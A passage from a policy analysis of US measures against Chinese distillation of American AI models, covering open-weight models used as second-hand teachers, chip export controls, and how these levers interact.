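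A company that distills a model with published weights spends almost nothing on access. It pays no reseller, needs no false identity and can read the model's full output probabilities.

The levers therefore have to stop every developer that might publish a distilled model. The US agencies accuse six companies. Suppose that the levers stop each of them with a probability of 90%, and that their chances are independent. The probability that at least one gets through is

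$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

At 70% for each company, it rises to 88%.

Second-hand distillation loses some capability, because a student usually falls short of its teacher and its own student may fall short again. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. A developer that lost all access to Claude and GPT could switch to a teacher that was only a few months behind. But this assumes that open-weight models keep improving at their present rate. If their developers also rely on distillation, a ban that worked against all of them would gradually widen the gap.

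The publishers could also decide to release fewer open-weight models. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases. Fewer open-weight releases would limit the spread of distilled abilities, but would also deprive many honest developers of useful models.

American companies also benefit from second-hand distillation. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a route in which a Chinese company allegedly extracts abilities from an American model and publishes its own model, which a Western company then lawfully trains further. Sequoia points out that Western companies lack a lawful way to learn directly from the best American models.

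### Other teachers and other chips

Even if a ban covered every American model, distillers could still use Chinese ones, over which the US government has little control. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that such models can also be good teachers. They are less useful for teaching skills that no Chinese model has yet, which are the skills a distiller would pay most for.

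A lab needs more time to replace its chips than to replace the teacher model it distills from. Moonshot is particularly exposed to the November rule because it trains its models on rented computing power abroad. It plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' sources. Z.AI, which was already on the Entity List, had to look for alternatives earlier and is less exposed.

Epoch AI expects export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production to keep the American lead in computing from narrowing much for two or three years, but it is much less sure about the years after that. If Chinese chips become plentiful, $K$ will fall and chip controls will matter less, while the levers on access will be unaffected. Chip controls themselves somewhat speed up the growth of Chinese chip production, because companies that can't buy from NVIDIA are guaranteed customers for Chinese suppliers.

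### Where the levers work against each other

Chip controls can make second-hand distillation more common, because a developer with too few chips to serve its customers has more reason to publish its weights. Any company that wants a teacher model can then download this one, which makes it easier to copy even if the controls weakened it or delayed its release.

Access restrictions can send honest users to Chinese competitors. In the earlier example of identity checks, a provider with 10 million accounts lost about 5,000 honest customers. If each paid a Chinese provider $50 a month instead, that provider would earn $3 million a year, more than half the computing cost in the running example. It would also receive their requests, which show what real customers want a model to do. Country bans have the same effect on a larger scale wherever a Chinese model is good enough and an American one is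 unavailable.

Withholding American models strengthens this effect. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* that Z.AI was catching up in cybersecurity while Washington tightened its oversight of advanced models. A security team that can't get an American model may choose Z.AI's. The restrictions would then leave distillers with less to copy, but Z.AI would gain customers even if it did no distillation.

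The limits on remote access may have made small training runs cheaper. The Business Times reports that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese demand. One month's prices can't establish the cause. But if the loss of large Chinese customers did lower rents, a smaller Chinese company whose data centre stayed below the licence threshold could fine-tune a student model for less than before the rule.

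American providers could win back some of the companies that build on Chinese models by licensing their outputs for training. This would create the lawful route that Sequoia finds missing. But if a licensed company then published the weights of its student model, Chinese developers could learn from that model without an account with the American provider. A licence could forbid publication, though many startups choose Chinese models partly because they can run and modify them freely.
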